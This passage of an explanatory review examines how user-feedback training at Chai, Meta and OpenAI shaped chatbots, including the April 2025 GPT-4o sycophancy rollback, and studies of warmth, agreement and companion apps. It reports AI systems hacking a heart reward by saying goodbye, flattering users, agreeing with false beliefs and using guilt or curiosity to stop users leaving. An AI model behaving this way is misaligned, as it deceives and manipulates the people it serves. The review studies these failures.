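Chai also left the longest conversations out of its averages. Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can change the average considerably from day to day, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a sensible statistical fix, but it removes the users that anyone worried about dependence would want data on. A chatbot version that lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 150 would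 also get no credit, because that conversation would drop out of the average.

Star ratings were a weak signal, with 84% of them at the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Models trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened them by about 9% and 10% respectively. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the highest-rated ones.

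### Meta and the heart

Meta's experiment changed the model itself in Meta AI, a general assistant. To choose a feedback signal, Han and colleagues compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down from a new user's first day predicted whether that person would still be active 8 to 14 days after starting. They adjusted for the number of messages the person sent on the first day and for how often they generated images. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, they were 7% lower. Han and colleagues chose hearts because of this result, because a heart's meaning is clear, and because Meta has enough users to collect plenty of them.

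This is a correlation. Someone who likes the chatbot from the start will probably give more hearts and also come back, even if none of the replies that earned hearts caused the return.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million examples. Hearts are rare, so they oversampled hearted replies to make up 10% of the data. The model separated hearted from unhearted replies well, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores, since users rarely heart a refusal. Filtering the data did little to correct this, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety score instead.

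They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3, with helpfulness scored by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in offline tests | Replies containing "bye" |
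|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The larger gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies, and more than 998 replies in every thousand still got none. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%, and Han and colleagues calculated that range as if every message were independent. Some people must have sent many messages, which would widen the range and could easily make it include zero. The range for the 28% gain would still exclude zero with much more of this clustering.

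Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the most heart-optimised one. These are percentages of a reward model's score, which has no natural zero, so the absolute differences are more meaningful. The larger drop was 0.25. The standard formula for converting score differences into preference rates suggests that annotators would prefer the original version's reply to the most heart-optimised version's about 56% of the time. For the middle version the figure is 52%, a loss most people would struggle to notice.

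The extra hearts are also weak evidence of better retention, which was the reason for choosing hearts. The first-day correlation was for a difference of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts, but the live test raised the overall rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts made people stay, a change that small would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Any meaningful effect on retention would have to come from whatever changed in the replies. Han and colleagues list optimising for retention as future work.

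The replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In these conversations, a warmer reply could do the most good, but unearned warmth could also do the most harm, and counting hearts doesn't show which happened.

The model learned to win hearts by saying goodbye, a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The model sometimes said goodbye at the wrong moment. One optimised version answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The most heavily optimised version replied to a string of gibberish with repeated "Bye!"s. Both optimised versions ended their replies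 with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did. When a user said their day was going badly, the original chatbot offered to listen and asked, "What's on your mind?" The reply optimised for hearts left out that question, said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources.

Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the middle version, though its use of "bye" had almost tripled. They suggest, but didn't try, counting predicted hearts only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness. That would allow a goodbye to someone who is leaving and penalise one to someone who has just arrived.

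### What the two signals reward

Under Chai's main label, any reply that ends a conversation is a failure, even a kind goodbye late at night, whereas under Meta's label a warm farewell is among the best replies. Training on Chai's label rewards a chatbot for asking another question to keep the conversation going. Meta's heart-trained versions asked half as many questions.

Whether learning from users makes a chatbot clingy therefore depends on which reaction the company counts and when in a conversation people tend to have it. The two tests also differ in other ways. Chai ran a companion app and picked between drafts from a weak model, while Meta retrained a much stronger assistant. But the opposite treatment of farewells follows from the labels themselves and would hold for any model.

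It is unclear which signal is better for users. Rewarding the next message could lead the chatbot to keep someone up who had been ready to sleep, and rewarding hearts could lead it to hurry a lonely person out of a conversation they had only just begun. A designer starting from scratch would presumably want the chatbot to say goodnight when the user is tired and ask what is wrong when the user is upset, but neither another message nor a heart shows which situation the user is in.

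### Meta's characters

The fullest disclosure so far is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026), which describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. They tested each of the other eight on live users for a week, usually sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one.

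The team measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at least once during the week. A version that drove away casual users would raise depth, because the average would then cover only those who remained, so a rise in both measures is stronger evidence than a rise in depth alone. In this table, an asterisk marks a change whose 95% margin of error excludes zero. The last column gives the share of comparisons on real users' prompts in which the team's reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's.

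| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% |

Only four of the eight versions had clear gains on both measures, and version 8's estimate for breadth is slightly negative, so Nie and colleagues are generous in counting seven as improvements on both. Still, a rise of nearly a fifth in activity within a week is large for a new version of a chatbot people were already using.

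Not all of the gain came from better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which account for nearly all of its gain in breadth, and in version 10 the characters began to send pictures unprompted. But the characters also refused and lectured less, and the share of test replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. The same process made the characters much better at staying in character, which benefits people who design them with care. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

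Version 12 is the most instructive because it scored best with the reward model but not with users. The team had optimised it so far that its replies won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, yet breadth stayed flat and depth fell. On conversations from internal testers, it won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the quirks of the reward model's training data, and they set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%. Their results support this rule only weakly, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded the limit on user traffic and were among the most successful. The gap between the win rates on user traffic and on internal testers' conversations looks like the better warning sign, because no other version had one nearly as large.

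Most of the training signal came from paid annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Nie and colleagues relied less on users' own reactions because they found several problems with them. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a reward model trained on thumbs scores long answers above useful questions. They also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which trains the reward model to give flattery high scores. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between topics such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the reward model can predict reactions well just by recognising the topic. It also relies on how happy the user already seemed, when it should be judging the latest reply.

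The team therefore ruled out using predicted thumbs-ups or predicted continuations as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and used them only as extra scores when choosing example replies for the model to imitate. Han and colleagues, at the same company, had used predicted hearts directly in training. The two teams independently noticed that people reward farewells, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of one dataset.

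Even so, users' behaviour shaped the characters. Annotators guided each step, but users' activity in the live tests determined whether a version counted as progress.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people. More seriously, OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and started restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

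In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its short first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it published a longer account of the update, which had combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

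OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, whose job is to chat with a new model and judge how it feels, said that its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process (it has since promised one), so it had to weigh these testers' impressions against the good results. It decided to release the model, which it has since described as "the wrong call".

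Almost everything in that account is OpenAI's own judgment in hindsight. The company published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much users preferred the update, or on which measure.

### What reporters added

Much of the rest comes from journalism. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful before the A/B test. The winner was known inside the company as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

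Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This doesn't quite match OpenAI's account, in which the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. But if the reporters' sources are right, people at OpenAI had identified sycophancy by name before the launch, and the company knew more when it released the model than its own account suggests.

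The accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI teams analyzed HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI says only that several changes contributed to the shift and that user feedback probably amplified it.

ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH once it was public, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the A/B test. A test averages over everyone, including the many people who will never post a complaint, and each of them sees the flattery only in their own conversations. People who compared screenshots online could see that ChatGPT was praising everybody's ideas, including one for a café that would serve soggy cereal. It's quite possible that most users liked HH and that the critics were still right about it.

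OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic, so the rollback did not return ChatGPT to a neutral baseline. GG remained the default for months, and the same reporters found that some users had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in that time. OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less validating. The company set GPT-4o's final retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, according to Fortune (2026).

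User feedback had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how OpenAI moved towards training on users' reactions and away from professional evaluators. ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Schechner and colleagues also report that early versions trained heavily on this kind of signal improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, and that some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

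Yet usage rose, and one person who worked on the model called the effect on daily active users "a 'wow' bump". This comes from a single anonymous source describing a dashboard, which is weaker evidence than a randomised test because other things change at the same time. If the account is accurate, people were coming back for some reason other than the model being cleverer.

### Why the effect of the thumbs signal is unknown

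ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI's April update, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. The update also included other changes, so comparing the old version with the new one measures their combined effect, not the effect of the ratings alone.

To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would need to train the same update without it and compare the two versions. Even then, the result might not apply to other versions, because the signal's effect may depend on the other changes in the update. In a hypothetical example, adding the signal to the March version might raise the share of sycophantic replies by 2 percentage points, while adding it after the other changes had weakened the main reward might raise the share by 15. Fully measuring how the three changes interact would require training and testing all eight combinations of them.

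OpenAI assessed the changes one at a time before combining them, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, so those checks weren't designed to catch it. The teams that examined HH afterwards may know more, but the company hasn't published a comparison.

Users give a thumbs rating to a single reply, but in side-by-side choices they compare two. Those choices had influenced GPT-4o before thumbs ratings were added. When Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges users liked, they could mean either signal or both.

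Meta's hearts experiment isolates the effect of feedback much better, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. It shows that rewarding a positive reaction can by itself make a chatbot more effusive. But Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and hearts are a different signal from thumbs-ups. Together with the biases that Nie and colleagues found in thumbs data, their result makes it likely that the thumbs signal pushed ChatGPT towards flattery in April 2025, but it doesn't show how far.

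### Return rates as a company target

A simpler measure, whether people come back, underlies most of these signals. Chai called retention the measure companies will often aim to optimise, and Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted it. OpenAI adopted it later. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company began tracking how often people used the product in early 2023, which was controversial among colleagues who cared about research. By April 2025, according to the reporters, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important yardstick.

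OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about how much time people spent than about whether they left having done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

This argument has some merit, because people tend not to return to a chatbot that has wasted their time. XiaoIce's designers made a similar argument for averaging over months. Chai's results offer some support, since one of its versions raised retention by a quarter while barely lengthening conversations.

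But a return visit doesn't show why the person came back. A student who gets good help with chemistry may return daily, and so may someone who is emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The measure also counts some successes as failures. If a chatbot helps someone reconcile with their sister, and they then ring her instead of talking to the chatbot, their daily use stops. OpenAI's remedy after April 2025 was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which has the problem with longer horizons that Carroll and colleagues identified.

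In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. New customers add to that count, but another of the main ways to increase it is to raise the return rate by getting existing users to come back more often.

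Schechner and colleagues report that two months later, Altman told staff in a memo to put side projects on hold and improve ChatGPT, in part through "better use of user signals". They write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now get the benefits. He may have been right, since OpenAI knew far more about sycophancy by then than it had in April. But the memo shows that OpenAI still regarded user feedback as one of its best tools for growth, even after that feedback had produced a model it had to withdraw.

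### Outcomes that nobody measured

Chai counted messages, regenerated replies, stars and return visits. Meta counted hearts in one project and activity in the other. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The published tests leave the benefits as uncertain as the harms, because none of them included questions about whether users felt less lonely, slept better, saw more of their friends or had begun to feel that they couldn't manage without the chatbot.

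The tests were also short. Nie and colleagues compared versions over seven days, and Chai followed its users for thirty. A week is long enough to show whether people enjoy a warmer chatbot, but dependence and a loss of interest in talking to other people could take longer than either test to develop. So could the confidence that a shy person might gain from practising conversation.

Even a long test of the usual size would miss rare harms. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would have a serious crisis in a given month, and that a new version doubled the risk. With 10,000 people in each group, as in Chai's retention tests, the company could expect one crisis a month with the old version and two with the new one, a difference that often occurs by chance. Across 500 million users, the same doubling would mean 50,000 more crises a month, and the average rating could still rise.

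Larger groups and longer tests would help, but the companies would still have to ask users how they were doing. They had already done the difficult part by randomly assigning people to versions that differed in warmth. A short questionnaire for each group, before the test and again some weeks after, would have let them measure loneliness rather than just hearts. People who are doing badly may not answer, but the results could have linked a change in training directly to a change in people's lives.

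## Short experiments on warmth, agreement and trust

The companies' live tests did not measure effects on users' judgement. Academic researchers have measured some of these effects in controlled experiments lasting a few minutes or a single session. Such experiments are too short to reveal dependence, but they can show whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate and whether one conversation changes what a person believes or plans to do.

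Short experiments can also separate warmth, which is mainly a matter of tone, from agreement, which is a matter of content. The two usually change together in a product. A chatbot that tells someone "I can hear how much this hurt, and I think you owe her an apology" is warm but doesn't agree, whereas "Your decision was justified" agrees without warmth. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested all four combinations of tone (complimentary or neutral) and content (adopting the user's position or keeping a balanced one). If agreement causes the harm, a developer could in principle remove it and keep the warmth.

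### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how warmth affects a model. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations with people, making the style warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. No one rated the replies, so the experiment shows what may happen once a model is warm but doesn't test whether user feedback makes models warm.

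The original and warm versions answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points.

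The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the claim, but the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

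A developer could easily miss the problem because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models gave shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This makes warmth the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

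### How much of the loss comes from warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues counted "validating language" as part of warmth, along with empathy and informality, so their training may have directly taught the models some agreement. But the warm models also made more mistakes on plain questions, where the user had stated no belief to agree with. Agreement therefore can't explain the whole loss of accuracy.

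The training data may explain more of the decline. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) added controls for training on ShareGPT, the collection of conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues used, and reports that much of the decline came from the shift to that data rather than from the warm rewriting. The results from the cold models don't rule this out, because making the replies direct and concise might have offset some of the harm from the data.

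The same paper also has evidence against warmth, since using reinforcement learning to reward empathy made the model more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at being honest about beliefs. This method is closer than Ibrahim and colleagues' to training on users' hearts, because the model learns from a score for how a reply comes across. Adapting the tone to the task was better for honesty than making the model warm throughout, though it improved empathy less consistently.

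Instructions can also make a model warmer without retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this reduced reliability less, and less consistently, than retraining did, although one model's error rate still rose by up to 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs.

*FIGS* (2026) tests the opposite instruction, to prioritise accuracy, on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Of its 500 conversations, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 test whether the model gives validation that the user deserves. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic, but seven of the eight withheld deserved validation in at most 5.5% of cases. The accuracy instruction made all eight less sycophantic but also less willing to give deserved validation. A prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had the latter effect on two of the four assistants tested on a smaller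 set. It is therefore hard to reduce sycophancy with a simple instruction without also reducing deserved support, although the results for the other two assistants suggest that it is possible.

### How a preference for support becomes agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters often preferred answers that agreed with the user, which became a common explanation for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, retested this finding on three large collections of human choices between replies. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, as a share of all comparisons, and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

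| Who chose | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Real users of Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it is harmless because the user was right. But it was much stronger among Chatbot Arena's users when someone made a wrong claim about morals or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these users may pick whichever reply they like, while the annotators in five countries may think more about values. The collections also differ in their topics and in the models compared, so the reason for the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

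The scoring instructions used in training can also teach a chatbot to agree with users. Many developers use a language model instead of human raters to judge replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had another model write the rubrics for this judge. They asked for a rubric that rewarded supportiveness and didn't mention sycophancy. The resulting rubric rewarded replies that "validate" users' views and penalised those that challenged the user. A small model trained with this rubric wrongly agreed with users 6.0 percentage points more often than the same model trained with a rubric for the opposite value.

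Across 20 such values, including empathy and social harmony, the average difference was 3.0 points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. It does show one way that a company trying to make a supportive chatbot could end up with an agreeable one.

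### Memory and long conversations

A chatbot with memory can also agree with opinions the user gave in earlier conversations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting a stored belief or preference shape an answer that it shouldn't affect. Suppose a user once said they distrusted antidepressants and now asks for a neutral comparison of treatments for depression. A chatbot that plays down the drugs is being sycophantic, even though the user didn't repeat their opinion in the new request. It would be useful, however, for the chatbot to remember that the user can't swallow tablets.

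For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without them as context. Context usually increased agreement. The largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, came when the model received a summary of the user like those that memory features store. Some models became more agreeable even with artificial context unrelated to the user.

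This leaves open whether length or personal content is responsible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two by giving 14 models the same questions from invented users, preceded by different kinds of text. They counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

| What came before the question | Change in wrongful agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A paragraph describing the user | +7.0 |
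| The same paragraph, then a long personal conversation | +3.5 |
| The same paragraph, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, with no description | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation, with no description | −1.5 |

A description of somebody else made little difference to wrongful agreement. A long exchange about science and coding slightly reduced it, so length alone wasn't the problem. Personal conversation increased wrongful agreement even when it came from a different user. A chatty social context may therefore encourage agreement by itself.

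All 14 models agreed more when they had the user's description, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Without any added context, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages that discouraged disagreement and 14% of those that invited it. The users were invented, and the researchers wrote each question to draw agreement from one particular user, so real memories, which are patchier, may have less effect.

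### Advice about personal conflicts

These tests don't show how agreement affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with people who wanted advice about a conflict.

The researchers first found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

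Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that took their side or told them they were wrong. One of these also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants were told the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

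| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
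| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

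People rated the reply higher when they were told a person wrote it, but this didn't change how much it influenced their judgement. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that they instructed the critical chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore compare a chatbot that always approves with one that always condemns. They can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. The researchers left out a neutral reply because participants tended to read neutrality as approval.

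In the live experiment, nobody established who was at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, and some participants had probably done nothing they needed to apologize for. For them, feeling more in the right could have been an improvement. The case for harm is stronger in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be wrong, but those participants had no real relationship to lose.

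### Tone and agreement compared

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether warmth or agreement affected people's judgement by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend without changing its content. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, either alone or combined with agreement. Agreeing replies shifted both by more than a point, whatever their tone.

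*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests how agreement could make users overconfident without any warmth. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with help from a chatbot. A sycophantic helper chooses examples that fit the user's current guess, whereas examples drawn at random from everything the rule allows might contradict it. Even if every example is true, the user will become too confident. The 105 people who worked with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. The effect was small, but the task involved no feelings or flattery.

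In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, agreement increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but by roughly half a point less when the tone was friendly. That difference was only just statistically significant, but it would make sense if friendliness and agreement together sounded insincere.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into three parts. People who found a chatbot more excited tended to trust it more (a correlation of about 0.25), and those who found it more obsequious tended to trust it less (−0.26 to −0.34). Seeing it as uncritically agreeable was almost unrelated to trust. This last result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement increases trust. Agreement may increase trust mainly when users mistake it for an independent opinion. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair,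 so they may not have noticed that it was agreeing uncritically.

Few people seem to see warmth as a reason to trust a chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a chatbot's answers, only seven participants mentioned warmth in their written comments. Four of them held it against the chatbot, including one who complained that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful. Warmth could still influence people who don't mention it.

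On this evidence, agreement harms people's judgement more directly than warmth does. Warmth matters mainly because training for it can make a model more likely to agree with users and less accurate, though how much less is disputed. None of these experiments trained a model to be warm and then measured its effect on people.

### Why the ratings matter

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the reply that made people less willing to apologise also got higher ratings for quality. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score such replies higher. Training for retention would also encourage them, if people returned to the chatbot as they said they would. The person who didn't get an apology isn't part of the conversation, so they can't rate the reply.

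Cheng and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on their participants' ratings, so the effect of such feedback is a prediction. Their design also shows only that people prefer agreement to condemnation. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five kinds of reply to personal and work conflicts, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants thought better of neutral or affirmative replies than of critical or sycophantic ones. If users' ratings follow the same pattern, feedback would push a harsh chatbot towards affirming people, but not necessarily all the way to flattery.

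The most useful reply for training would be kind and candid about the user's mistake. Cheng and colleagues' friendly critical replies come close, but the friendly tone didn't significantly raise their quality ratings. This experiment therefore gives developers little reason to expect that warmth alone will make criticism popular.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps can also use warmth to work against what a user wants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when someone tries to end a conversation. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest ones. A farewell gives an app a clear moment to try to keep the user talking.

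The researchers tested six apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and examined the app's reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
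| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

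| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

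Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. The researchers' headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement is based on the number of messages, which started close to zero. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds. Real users might be harder to keep in the conversation, because they may be leaving to sleep or collect a child, whereas the participants had finished a paid task.

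The reply that hinted at one more thing worked by making people curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but didn't increase how much people expected to enjoy the conversation. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on an established bond.

Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the manipulative replies, but not the extra time they stayed. Some people stayed just long enough to object, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Others were polite, and some tried to reassure the chatbot while repeating that they had to go. Guilt explained none of the effect, even when the replies seemed designed to make people feel guilty. Guilt may matter more for someone who has talked to the same companion for months, and interviews with users trying to leave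 companions are a better source on that question.

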